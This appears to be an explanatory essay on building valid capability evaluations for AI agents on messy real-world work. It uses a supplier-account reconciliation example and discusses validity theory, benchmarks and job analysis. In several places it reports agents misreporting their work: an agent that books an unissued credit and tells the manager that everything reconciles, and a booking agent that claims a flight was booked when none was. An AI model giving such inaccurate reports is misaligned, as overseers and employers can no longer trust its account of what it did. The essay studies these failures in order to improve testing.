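# Designing Capability Evaluations for AI Systems on Complex, Messy Real-World Tasks

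## What an evaluation on realistic work consists of

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a task, records what happens and turns the record into a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many systems attempt under the same rules. In the early years of large language models (AI models that produce text and can now use it to operate software), the tasks were usually questions, and the score was the share of correct answers.

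Companies now deploy these models as agents. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. People give agents jobs such as fixing a program, answering customers or closing a company's books. Agents are hard to test on these jobs because the person asking for the work may not have said exactly what they want, the necessary information is scattered across emails and files, and there is often no answer key.

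### One run, from instruction to score

Suppose a mid-sized wholesaler buys from several dozen suppliers and wants to know whether an agent could reconcile its supplier accounts. Someone in the finance office currently does this at the end of each month. For each supplier, they compare the amount the ledger shows the company owes with the amount the supplier claims in its invoices and statements, work out why the two differ, and correct the ledger where it is wrong. Invoices arrive as attachments in a shared mailbox, sometimes twice. Buyers make agreements with suppliers by email and forget to tell the finance office. The ledger has errors, including an invoice that a clerk entered twice and a payment recorded under a different supplier with a similar name.

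The evaluator starts by building a task, which consists of instructions, an environment and a way to score the result. The instructions read like a note from the finance manager, who wants the March supplier accounts reconciled, the clear errors corrected and a short list of what is still open. They do not mention the duplicate invoice. The environment is a copy of the mailbox, the invoice folder and the ledger, frozen at month end so that every attempt starts from the same state and no mistake costs real money. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping work, sets up its tasks in much the same way. Each of its invented companies has an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs, and the agent has to find the relevant files itself.

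The next component is the agent, which combines a model with a harness. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs the harness, the software that supplies tools, manages memory and runs the loop of actions. When the model's output requests a spreadsheet, the harness opens it, passes back the contents and prompts the model for the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is therefore always a test of the model and harness together. Some evaluators therefore make the parts of an evaluation interchangeable. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with the task, agent and environment.

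A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In this run, the agent opens the ledger and works through the supplier statements. The ledger overstates what is owed to one supplier. The agent finds the duplicate invoice and reverses the second entry. It also finds the misdirected payment and moves it to the right account. A third supplier claims more than the ledger shows because nobody has booked an invoice for a delivery that arrived partly damaged. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, along with an email from the supplier's sales representative saying that a credit for the damaged goods should be fine. It books the invoice, deducts the credit, and writes a final note telling the manager that all accounts now reconcile.

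The deduction is a mistake. The supplier has not issued a credit note (the document that would reduce the debt), and the sales representative may have no authority to promise one. A careful clerk would have booked the full amount and listed the credit as open. The ledger now shows less than the company owes, and because the note lists no open items, nobody will chase the supplier for the missing document.

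A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, turns the run into a score. A program can compare the final ledger with a reference version. *FinBalance* (2026), another accounting benchmark, replays a model's entries through a ledger and compares the result with journal entries that the model never saw. This kind of comparison checks the ledger itself rather than the agent's closing message, which can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports a flight as booked when the database holds no reservation.

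A program will struggle to grade the note to the manager, so the evaluator also writes a rubric, a list of criteria that an accountant or a second model can use to check the work. The rubric has to stay hidden from the agent, as it does in *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of simulated organisations, because the agent could otherwise use it as a set of instructions.

Suppose a run meets ten of the rubric's twelve criteria. The evaluator could report that the agent did 83% of the work. If every criterion must be met, the same run fails. The evaluator could also ask an experienced finance manager whether she would sign off the accounts, and she would say no.

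Benchek and colleagues describe a real run with the same pattern, in which a model had to reconcile a law firm's ledger of costs advanced to clients. The model confirmed that the balances agreed, caught a small labelling error and met nearly half of the criteria. It missed the error the experts had built the task around, a set of legal fees that the firm had booked as an expense when they belonged on the balance sheet. The model never opened the document that specified how to treat these fees. It treated a zero balance in both places as evidence that the books were correct, but the balance was zero because the fees were in the wrong account.

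Ten out of twelve could be poor work or could be what most clerks manage on a busy day, so the evaluator still needs a standard of comparison. A human baseline provides one by measuring how well people do the same tasks and how long they take. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Having people attempt the tasks also exposes broken ones. When independent experts re-solved a sample of the APEX-Accounting tasks from the files alone, their answer to one task differed from the official answer, and the team sent that task back for revision.

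The last part is the summary score, which combines many runs on many tasks into one number. It is the most widely shared part, and people who see it in a newspaper or a board meeting usually don't see the rest.

### Four questions behind one number

People read that number as the answer to at least four different questions.

An evaluation can measure what the system can do at its best. The evaluator gives the agent a good harness, a generous budget and several attempts, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is the relevant measure for many safety questions. If an agent can break into a computer network once in ten tries, that is enough for an attacker who can make ten tries.

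The system's usual performance matters more to the wholesaler than its best, because the wholesaler closes its books once a month and cannot pick the best of ten ledgers without someone who already knows the right answer. Models can also rank differently depending on which of these is measured. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested work with spreadsheets and documents in its late-2026 *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. One model leads if a single success in five attempts is enough, another leads on the average attempt, and a third leads if all five attempts have to succeed.

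An evaluation on realistic work also covers whether anyone can use the output. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it scored their work holistically, by judging whether the whole piece was fit for use, than when it scored the work with a fixed program. In the wholesaler's ledger, for example, most of the corrections are right, but the manager still cannot sign it.

Finally, an employer may want to know what the system adds to a person's work. Running the agent alone cannot show this, so the evaluator has to compare people who have the agent with people who do not. If the clerk needs as long to check the agent's corrections as to make them herself, the agent saves her no time, however well it scores. But an agent that fails the job as a whole may still find the duplicate invoice in a minute and save her a morning. Benchek and colleagues cite a Stanford survey which found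 that AI improved the quality of accountants' work. This is compatible with the paper's own finding that agents working alone seldom get a bookkeeping task entirely right.

### Messy work and fuzzy work

Discussions of realistic tasks often use the terms "messiness" and "fuzziness", which mean different things. Messiness refers to the features of real work that clean test tasks lack, such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources and unclear feedback. Fuzziness is how hard a task is to evaluate because its goal is unclear or its result is hard to check.

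The supplier accounts are messy in several ways. An email that accepts a disputed price cannot be unsent. The only buyer who remembers what the company agreed with a supplier has time for one question before the deadline. The accounting software accepts wrong entries without warning, whereas a programmer who breaks something often sees a test fail within seconds. New invoices keep arriving during the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's measurements, scores tasks against sixteen such factors, including whether the situation is novel and whether the environment changes.

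Realistic work is messy partly because of its documents. In a sample task from *Skill2Env* (2026), the agent reconciles one supplier's invoices for a quarter. The folder also holds an invoice from an earlier, closed engagement, which a colleague attached only to show the layout, and a letter from the supplier announcing higher rates, which the agent has to check against the contract before relying on it. Realistic work is also messy because some of the information it requires was never written down. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the example of ordinary email. Models write good messages, but to write a reply that follows up on last week's conversation, they need to know what the two people said.

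The task would still be fuzzy even if the files were in perfect order. Its goal is open to interpretation, because the manager asked for corrections to whatever was "clearly" wrong, and two competent accountants may disagree about what counts. The result can also be hard to check. If goods have arrived without an invoice, the company must estimate what it owes, and it may not find out until weeks later whether the estimate was sensible.

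A task can be messy or fuzzy without being both. Paying a batch of urgent supplier invoices is messy, because money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered, but it is hardly fuzzy, since the bank statement shows exactly who received what. Writing a one-page memo from three short documents on whether to drop a supplier is fuzzy, because sensible managers will disagree about whether the memo is any good. It isn't messy, since nothing can break and nothing is missing.

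Both properties make a test expensive to build and score, so evaluators are tempted to remove them, which also removes much of the work's difficulty. METR acknowledges that its own tasks are "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks.

### From exams to environments

Early evaluations were mostly exams, which were cheap to run, easy to mark, and a reasonable choice for models that could only answer questions. As models improved, many exams became saturated, meaning that the best systems all scored near the top and the exam no longer separated them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the firm responded by moving its main index from saturated knowledge tests towards harder business tasks. A deeper problem, as *READY or Not* (2026) notes, is that an exam scores isolated answers, which leaves open whether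 a system can carry out a job. An agent that misreads an invoice at the third step will base the next thirty steps on that mistake, and a list of separate questions cannot reveal this. Evaluators therefore began to place agents in working copies of websites and desktop computers. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) judges the first of these tasks to be mostly short and narrow, and tests complete workflows instead. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests whole projects, in which the agent has to build on its own earlier files, including any errors in them.

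### Why errors in both directions matter

Realistic tests can overstate or understate what a system can do. They may overstate it because developers train their models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, so a new test that a program can grade tends to resemble the training more than it resembles a job (METR, 2026). Understatement often comes from faults in the test. Anthropic describes tasks that required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the grader checked one particular location, so an agent could do the work correctly and still fail.

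The consequences of an inaccurate score depend on who relies on it. A developer or a government may use the score to decide which safeguards a model needs. If it is too low, a dangerous system can be released without them; if it is too high, people lose the use of a harmless system and take the next warning less seriously. An employer who trusts an inflated score may let the system handle the accounts and end up paying suppliers twice, while one who trusts a deflated score keeps staff on work that a machine could do. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, so errors in the scores carry over into their forecasts. According to Epoch AI, *AI 2027* based one of its forecasts on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI also warns against reading a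 one-hour horizon as proof that AI can do most tasks that take a person an hour.

An evaluator cannot resolve this by erring on the side of caution, because a cautious employer would assume that the agent is less capable than it looks, while a cautious safety team would assume that it is more capable.

Results can vary widely within a field such as accounting. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85% on the profession's certification exams. In July 2026, Benchek and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the nine much newer models they tested, got 9.5% of their bookkeeping tasks entirely right on a single attempt. Office projects look no easier. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026), which launched a benchmark of such projects, reported that the best model met every criterion on 3% of tasks. Newer models have since taken the lead, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase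 v1.1* ranks them only against one another. In DeliverBench (November 2026), all seven systems scored lower on the finished package than on the steps that led to it.

Models score lower on realistic work than on exams partly because of how the tasks are scored and chosen. Claude Fable 5 met more than half of the individual criteria in APEX-Accounting, but missing one was enough to fail a task. Benchek and colleagues also began with a much larger pool of tasks, written by the same kind of experts, on which leading models scored consistently high. They kept only the hardest companies, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. Whether agents appear fit to keep books therefore depends on which of these tasks are used to test them.

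## Stating the claim that the score has to support

Claude Fable 5's low score on APEX-Accounting is good evidence that the model, working alone, seldom gets a hard bookkeeping task entirely right, but poor evidence that AI cannot help keep a company's books. In research on testing, validity means how far evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score, so a benchmark can be valid for one interpretation and invalid for another.

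Evaluators should write down the claim they want the score to support before they build anything, because the claim determines which tasks they need. An evaluator who waits for the results will be tempted to pick whichever claim makes the score look impressive.

### Writing the claim down

"The agent can do accounting" is too vague to test. A usable claim names the system, the work, the conditions, the level of success and the decision that depends on the result.

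The system includes the harness as well as the model. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for agents that help operate electrical transformers, changing only how the agent organised its planning and tool use raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. A claim that names only the model omits a factor that can change the score by this much.

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing the work at a level between whole occupations and single skills. "Accounting" covers too many different jobs for one score to represent, while "extracting figures from invoices" is only a fragment of a job. The paper proposes 18 work activities in between, derived by clustering 8,372 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations. Reconciling supplier accounts would mainly combine two of these,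 inspection (comparing the ledger with the suppliers' statements) and record-keeping (correcting the ledger).

The conditions cover the materials and tools the agent gets, what it may decide by itself, and the stages of the work at which it starts and stops. An evaluator who hands the agent the relevant invoices will not learn whether it could have found them. Small changes in conditions can change the score a great deal. In PHMForge, an industrial maintenance benchmark that Patel and colleagues discuss, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were phrased vaguely, as machine operators phrase them.

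The level of success depends on what the evaluator checks. Hua and colleagues argue that it should be the work product, meaning whatever the agent leaves behind for the next person to review, file or act on. They apply this to single tasks from three benchmarks:

- In GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, a model has to build a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. Experts compare its file with one that a human professional made. This supports a claim about producing such a file to order, but nobody uses the tool in an actual grant review.
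- In OfficeQA Pro, a model has to find US defence spending figures in old Treasury bulletins and adjust them for inflation. The grader checks only the final number, so the score is no evidence that the model could write a memo whose sources and calculations a colleague could follow.
- In APEX-SWE, an agent has to write a script that uploads a file to a storage service. The tests check that the script runs and that the file arrives. This is closer to a real work product, though the task leaves out access reviews, monitoring and a plan for undoing the change.

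In the supplier accounts, the work product is the corrected ledger and the list of open items. The agent that deducted a credit the supplier had never issued got both wrong, and a grader that checked only whether the balances agreed might have passed it.

Finally, the claim has to state what decision the score will inform, because the same score may be good enough for one use and far too low for another. A wholesaler that wants the agent to draft work for its finance manager to approve can tolerate errors that she will catch. If the agent also pays the suppliers, the same errors cost money before anyone sees them.

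For the wholesaler, the evaluator settles on the following claim, with illustrative numbers. This version of the agent, working alone at month end with a mid-sized wholesaler's mailbox, invoice folder and ledger, produces supplier accounts and a list of open items. In at least nine month ends out of ten, an experienced finance manager would be right to sign them after half an hour's review. The wholesaler will use the result to decide whether the agent should prepare the accounts for the manager's approval. The claim does not cover paying suppliers, writing to them or working without review.

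A precise claim can still be false. Hua and colleagues offer a way to report what a benchmark covers and illustrate it on a few cases, but they stress that claims about productivity or safety in a particular workplace still need evidence from that workplace.

### What makes an interpretation valid

Testing researchers have traditionally distinguished three kinds of validity. Content validity is how well the tasks cover the work described in the claim. If real month ends often involve invoices in foreign currencies and the test has none, even a perfect score doesn't show that the system can handle them. Criterion validity is how closely scores track a real-world outcome, called the criterion, such as the number of corrections the finance manager has to make afterwards. Construct validity is how well scores reflect the ability or quality the evaluator wants to measure, called the construct.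 It matters most for qualities like "reasoning" or "financial judgment", where no single outcome could establish whether a system has them.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how to establish construct validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sets out the main positions and asks which suits language models.

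The oldest comes from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations with other constructs and with observable behaviour, which they called a nomological network. To validate a test, researchers check whether its scores behave as the network predicts. For example, scores on a reasoning test should rise and fall with scores on tests of related abilities such as working memory (convergent validity), and should be largely independent of scores on tests of unrelated ones (discriminant validity).

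In 1989, Samuel Messick treated validity as a single judgment about whether the evidence justifies what people infer from a score and do with it. This judgment takes into account content evidence, criterion evidence, and the consequences of using the test. If a test of bookkeeping agents rewarded short lists of open items, for example, developers might end up training agents to hide problems, and Messick would count that against the use of the test. Michael Kane later made this approach more practical by asking test developers to write out every inference between a performance and a decision, and then look for evidence on each.

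Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected this broad view in 2004. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because changes in temperature cause changes in its reading, whether or not people find the reading useful.

Freiesleben sides with Cronbach and Meehl. He thinks Borsboom's standard is too demanding for research on language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about particular places. He objects that Messick and Kane concentrate on what people infer from a score and offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means. To build Cronbach and Meehl's kind of network,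 researchers have to spell out that meaning before they write any test questions. Such a network is also easier to build for models than for people, because researchers can give one model hundreds of tests.

Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Two tests may agree because both reward some third quality. Freiesleben replies that any causal structure should show up as correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. A second difficulty is where the network should come from. Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities and revise it where models differ. This assumes that the relations between abilities in people are a reasonable guide to those in models, which is partly a matter of measurement invariance (whether a test measures the same thing in both).

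Kane's answer, which Freiesleben reports, matters more for realistic work. Kane distinguishes theoretical constructs, which usually need a network, from observable attributes, such as how well someone performs a certain kind of task. The wholesaler's claim is about an observable attribute, so the evaluator can defend it without a theory of reasoning. They would need one if they attributed the agent's success to "financial judgment" and predicted that the agent could also value a company.

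### Putting numbers on a network

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate the capabilities behind benchmark scores directly. The thesis starts from the latent factor model, which psychologists use for human abilities:

B = LF + E

Here B is a table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each AI model. F contains each model's level on a few hidden capabilities, L contains how strongly each benchmark depends on each capability, and E is error specific to individual benchmarks, such as error caused by a confusingly worded instruction.

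Kearns sees a problem with using this method for AI: larger models do better at almost everything, so the main "capability" it finds may largely be size. Observational scaling laws, an alternative from computer science, reduce the scores to a few components and use these to predict results on other benchmarks. This in effect sets E to zero, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the capability estimates. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In it, capabilities depend partly on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model), and benchmark scores depend on capabilities plus error. The scores are also transformed to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relation between capability and score.

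Kearns fitted the statistical models to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as logical deduction and detecting sarcasm. In the ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the benchmarks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, which looks more like a set of distinct capabilities. However, a version with the transformation but without model size gave almost the same split, so the transformation seems to account for most of the difference. Adding model size improved the two measures that weigh fit against complexity but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

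The comparison with scaling laws is also inconclusive. Kearns left out each set of questions in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and predicted how the highest-scoring fifth of models would do on the omitted set. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but its advantage over observational scaling laws could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637).

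Even a clear win would have been evidence only about the structure of exam questions. *PACE* (2026) comes a little closer to agents. It uses 100 non-agentic questions to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, and the predicted and actual rankings of models correlate at 0.81 on average. This could be evidence of convergent validity, or equally of a failure of discriminant validity, since agent benchmarks ought to measure something that ordinary questions don't. *PACE* predicts only other benchmark scores, so it provides no evidence about real-world work.

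### From the ledger to the decision

Kane's approach is more direct for the wholesaler's evaluator. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), by Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, adapts it to machine learning. The evaluator first sets out the four inferences that lead from the agent's performance to the decision: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The evaluator then gathers the evidence for and against each.

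Scoring turns what the agent did into a number. The agent that deducted the unissued credit should fail, even if its closing note sounds confident. To check the scoring, the evaluator can have two accountants mark the same runs independently and see how often they agree. The evaluator can also give the grader ledgers with known errors and correct ledgers that reach the right balances by an unusual route, to see whether it passes the bad ones or fails the good ones.

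Generalisation is the inference from the observed score to the score the agent would get on other tasks of the same kind. Suppose the agent passes 18 of 20 tasks. If all 20 use the same invented company with the same distinct supplier names, the result may be a poor guide to how the agent would do at a company whose suppliers have similar names. The evaluator needs to use repeated runs, several companies and more than one grader, and estimate how much the score varies across each.

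In extrapolation, the evaluator uses the test results to make a claim about real month ends. The test has a frozen mailbox and may use a script to play the buyer who remembers a deal with a supplier. In a real month end, invoices keep arriving and that buyer may be on holiday. Finance staff can provide evidence of content validity by judging whether the tasks resemble their own work and pointing out what is missing. Evidence of criterion validity is harder to get, because someone has to run the agent on real month ends, alongside the clerk, and compare the results with the test scores.

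Even if everything up to this point holds and the agent succeeds in nine months out of ten, the wholesaler needs to know what happens in the month it fails before making the decision. If the agent misses a credit note, the manager loses some time if she catches the error in her half-hour review, but the company underpays a supplier if she doesn't. The evaluator could give managers accounts with planted errors and count how many they find, and should also find out how often the clerk makes such mistakes today.

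Evidence for one inference does not make up for a lack of evidence for another. A thousand runs on an unrealistic mailbox can give a precise estimate of performance on unrealistic mailboxes, but they don't show how well the system would handle a real one. Evidence tends to be concentrated at the start of the chain, where it is easiest to collect. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, is unusually explicit about this imbalance. It sets out all four inferences for its own ratings but reports evidence only for parts of scoring and generalisation.

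### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic survey of current practice. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each of these, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its creators make. Agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the survey's percentages should be treated as approximate.

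Most papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Datasets that happened to be available were the only source of questions for 12.3% and a partial source for another 27.0%. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which leaves the generalisation step largely unsupported. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, so extrapolation is little better supported. Only about half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

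Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define what they are measuring, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose tasks that represent the whole area, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify their claim about what the benchmark measures. They use AIME, a school mathematics competition, as an example of how convenient data can mislead. Its questions have numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so a benchmark built on them would not reveal that models struggle with larger numbers.

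*When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues' summary for general readers, quotes an academic reviewer who describes the advice as "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". The survey also misses some relevant benchmarks, because it excludes those that companies release without peer review and ends in 2024, before the current wave of benchmarks for agents.

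### Ranking systems by how well their results carry over

Leaderboards usually rank agents by average score. Patel and colleagues propose ranking them by "predictive validity", which they define as the correlation between a system's rank on the leaderboard's tasks and its rank on other tasks.

Its main evidence comes from a 2025 competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. Organisers compared the public rankings with rankings on hidden tasks. For planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was informative but far from perfect. For carrying out the work, it was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.64 and 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat this result as suggestive only.

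They propose three tests of whether a ranking carries over. The mildest holds back a random part of the benchmark. A harder one ranks agents on some kinds of equipment and tests them on another, much as an evaluator might rank bookkeeping agents on wholesalers and then try them on manufacturers. The hardest rewrites tasks without changing what they require, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant information. The results would feed into a score for each system:

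PV = α × (average score) − β × (instability of rank) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks)

The first penalty applies to systems whose rank shifts between the three tests, and the second to systems that do well on some tasks and badly on others. The paper doesn't specify how large the weights α, β and γ should be, but it does state conditions under which the proposal would fail. For instance, if rankings on the original and the new tasks correlate at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three tests, the ordinary leaderboard was good enough.

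Nobody has run this experiment yet. The supporting material comes only from industrial maintenance, and much of it from unpublished student and technical reports. More importantly, all three tests compare benchmark tasks with other benchmark tasks. In psychology, predictive validity usually means that a test predicts a later outcome outside the test, such as job performance. Patel and colleagues propose to measure something closer to Kane's generalisation, with a step towards extrapolation when the equipment changes. They say they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in use, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. A ranking would also not answer the wholesaler's question, because the best of ten agents may still produce accounts that the manager should not sign.

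## Choosing tasks that represent the work

The claim about the supplier accounts covers month ends in general, but the evaluator can build only a few dozen tasks, and these have to represent the month ends left out. Employers face the same problem when they design tests for job applicants. They usually solve it by studying the job before writing the test.

### Analysing the job

Job analysis, the systematic study of what a job consists of, starts with a list of duties. To list the duties of a finance clerk at a wholesaler, the evaluator watches the clerk through a month end, reads the company's procedures, and asks clerks at other wholesalers what the list is missing. Each entry should name an action and its result, such as "compares the supplier's statement with the ledger and explains every difference".

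People who know the job then rate each duty for how often it comes up and how much harm a mistake would do. The evaluator needs both ratings. Matching invoices to ledger entries happens hundreds of times a month, and most mistakes are easy to fix. Deciding whether an emailed promise of a credit counts may come up twice a month, but a wrong decision can leave a supplier underpaid. A test based on frequency alone would consist almost entirely of invoice matching.

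Ratings don't show what separates good work from bad, so the evaluator also collects critical incidents, which are specific accounts of times when someone did the job especially well or badly. John Flanagan, a psychologist who had studied American aircrews in the Second World War, described the method in 1954. The clerk might remember a temporary worker who made the accounts balance by adding an unexplained adjustment, which the auditors found a year later. The evaluator can build that situation into a task and have the grader look for the same error.

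Experts also leave out much of what they do because it has become automatic. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering these decisions. In a version that Gary Klein and colleagues developed with fire commanders in the 1980s, the interviewer goes through one difficult case several times and asks what the expert noticed at each point, what else they considered, and what a beginner would have missed. The clerk may say that she "just checks" the credits. When the interviewer asks about a particular credit, she explains that she never deducts one on the word of a sales representative. The agent that deducted the unissued credit broke this rule, which is not in the company's procedures.

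The evaluator can now make a grid, with duties as rows and the things that make them difficult as columns, such as a missing document, two documents that conflict, or suppliers with similar names. Each cell describes a kind of situation the tasks should cover. Picking real cases at random within each cell is best, because people who choose by hand tend to pick cases that are interesting or easy to set up.

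Rare but costly problems need more tasks than their frequency would justify, or the test may contain only one or two of them. The evaluator then has to correct for this when estimating how often the agent would succeed in real work:

overall success rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of real work × success rate in that group)

Suppose that 75% of past month ends were ordinary and 25% contained a rare, costly problem. The evaluator builds 12 tasks of each kind, and the agent passes 11 of the ordinary tasks and 6 of the others. Its raw score is 17 out of 24, or 71%, but its estimated pass rate on real month ends is 0.75 × 11/12 + 0.25 × 6/12, or 81%. The evaluator should also report the 50% pass rate on tasks with a costly problem separately, because the company could lose money in those months.

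### The military's hands-on tests

The most complete precedent for this approach is the US military's Job Performance Measurement project of the 1980s. In 1980, the Department of Defense acknowledged that a calibration error in its entrance test had let in many recruits who fell below its standards. Congress wanted to know whether those standards were related to job performance. The services couldn't say, because they had mostly compared entrance test scores with training grades.

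Each military service chose jobs that employed many people, mattered to its mission and called for different aptitudes. The jobs included infantry soldier, vehicle mechanic, medic and air traffic controller. For the jobs it studied most closely, the Army compiled long lists of tasks from manuals and surveys, asked experts to judge their importance and group similar ones together, and selected about 30 per job. It tested about half of these hands-on and all of them in written tests. The project's scientific advisers at the National Research Council favoured drawing tasks at random from within groups, because nobody can say how well a hand-picked set represents the rest.

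The hands-on tests were work samples, in which the candidate does part of the job. A medic might dress a wound while an examiner marked each step as right or wrong. The project's researchers used generalizability theory, a method for splitting the variation in scores by source, and found that a person's score depended far more on which tasks they were given than on which examiner did the marking.

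Hands-on testing needed equipment, trained examiners and hours of each person's time, so the services also tried measures that were easier to administer. Written tests of job knowledge agreed fairly well with the hands-on scores. Supervisors' ratings agreed only weakly with those scores, perhaps because supervisors see what someone usually does rather than what they can do with an examiner watching. The Air Force also had people explain at their workplace how they would carry out tasks that were too slow or dangerous to test. The entrance test correlated with hands-on performance at roughly 0.4, after a correction for the low scorers who had never enlisted. The standards were therefore related to job performance, but they left most of the differences between people unexplained.

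Models have done far better on accounting exams than on bookkeeping tasks, so evaluators should not assume that written tests are an equally good substitute for practical tasks.

### How well work samples predict performance

Psychologists had good reason to expect work samples to predict job performance. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991), a review published with the Council's report on the project, traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Wernimont and Campbell. They argued that a test should sample how someone behaves at work, whereas most tests measured signs of an underlying disposition. A work sample also lets abilities combine as they do on the job, which separate tests of each ability may miss.

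Much of the evidence Smith collects is favourable. In one study, maintenance mechanics at a food company repaired a gearbox and aligned a motor, among other tasks. Their scores correlated with their supervisors' evaluations, while none of the paper-and-pencil tests showed a statistically significant correlation. However, the results were better for physical work than for office work. In a 1974 review, 43% of the correlations between test scores and job performance reached 0.5 for physical tasks, compared with 21% for verbal tasks such as writing business letters.

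A test can also closely resemble the job and still fail to predict performance. In a 1971 study of sewing machine operators, applicants took tests that closely matched the real work, including one on a production machine running at a lower speed. The tests' correlations with the operators' earnings, which depended on how much they produced, were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Smith suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance. He also cites Robertson and Kandola's warning that some high correlations came from comparing a work sample with a longer one of the same kind. Such a correlation shows that the test is consistent, but not that it predicts performance on the job.

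For many years, the standard estimate of the correlation between work sample scores and job performance was 0.54. It came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of research on hiring, which ranked work samples first, just ahead of tests of general mental ability at 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimate for work samples to 0.33. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for, so the estimate of that share fell from about 29% to 11%.

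For work samples, the main reason was newer evidence. Schmidt and Hunter's figure came from a 1984 review, which Smith also cites, while Sackett's team used a larger review from 2005. Their paper is better known for criticising a common statistical adjustment. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hired, so low scorers may be missing from the data. This weakens the correlation between scores and performance, and researchers adjust it upwards to compensate. Sackett's team argued that earlier reviews had made large adjustments even to studies of existing staff, where usually few low scorers were missing. Without these adjustments, the estimate for general mental ability fell to 0.31, and structured interviews ranked highest at 0.42.

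Work samples are still among the better predictors, but an evaluator can't assume a test predicts performance just because it looks like the job. These figures all describe differences between people, and nobody has established that they hold for differences between AI systems.

### Three lists of the world's work

The wholesaler's evaluator is interested in a single job. Benchmarks that aim to cover the whole economy also need a sampling frame, the list of work from which they draw their tasks. Three of the largest such benchmarks use very different sampling frames.

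*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with each task weighted by its relevance, importance and frequency in O*NET. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and other experts reviewed them. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

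GDPval uses economic output only to choose which occupations to include. Every occupation contributes the same number of tasks, so a small one counts as much as a large one, and the score doesn't track GDP as the name suggests. GDPval also leaves out non-digital work, which may make up as much as 40% of an occupation's work.

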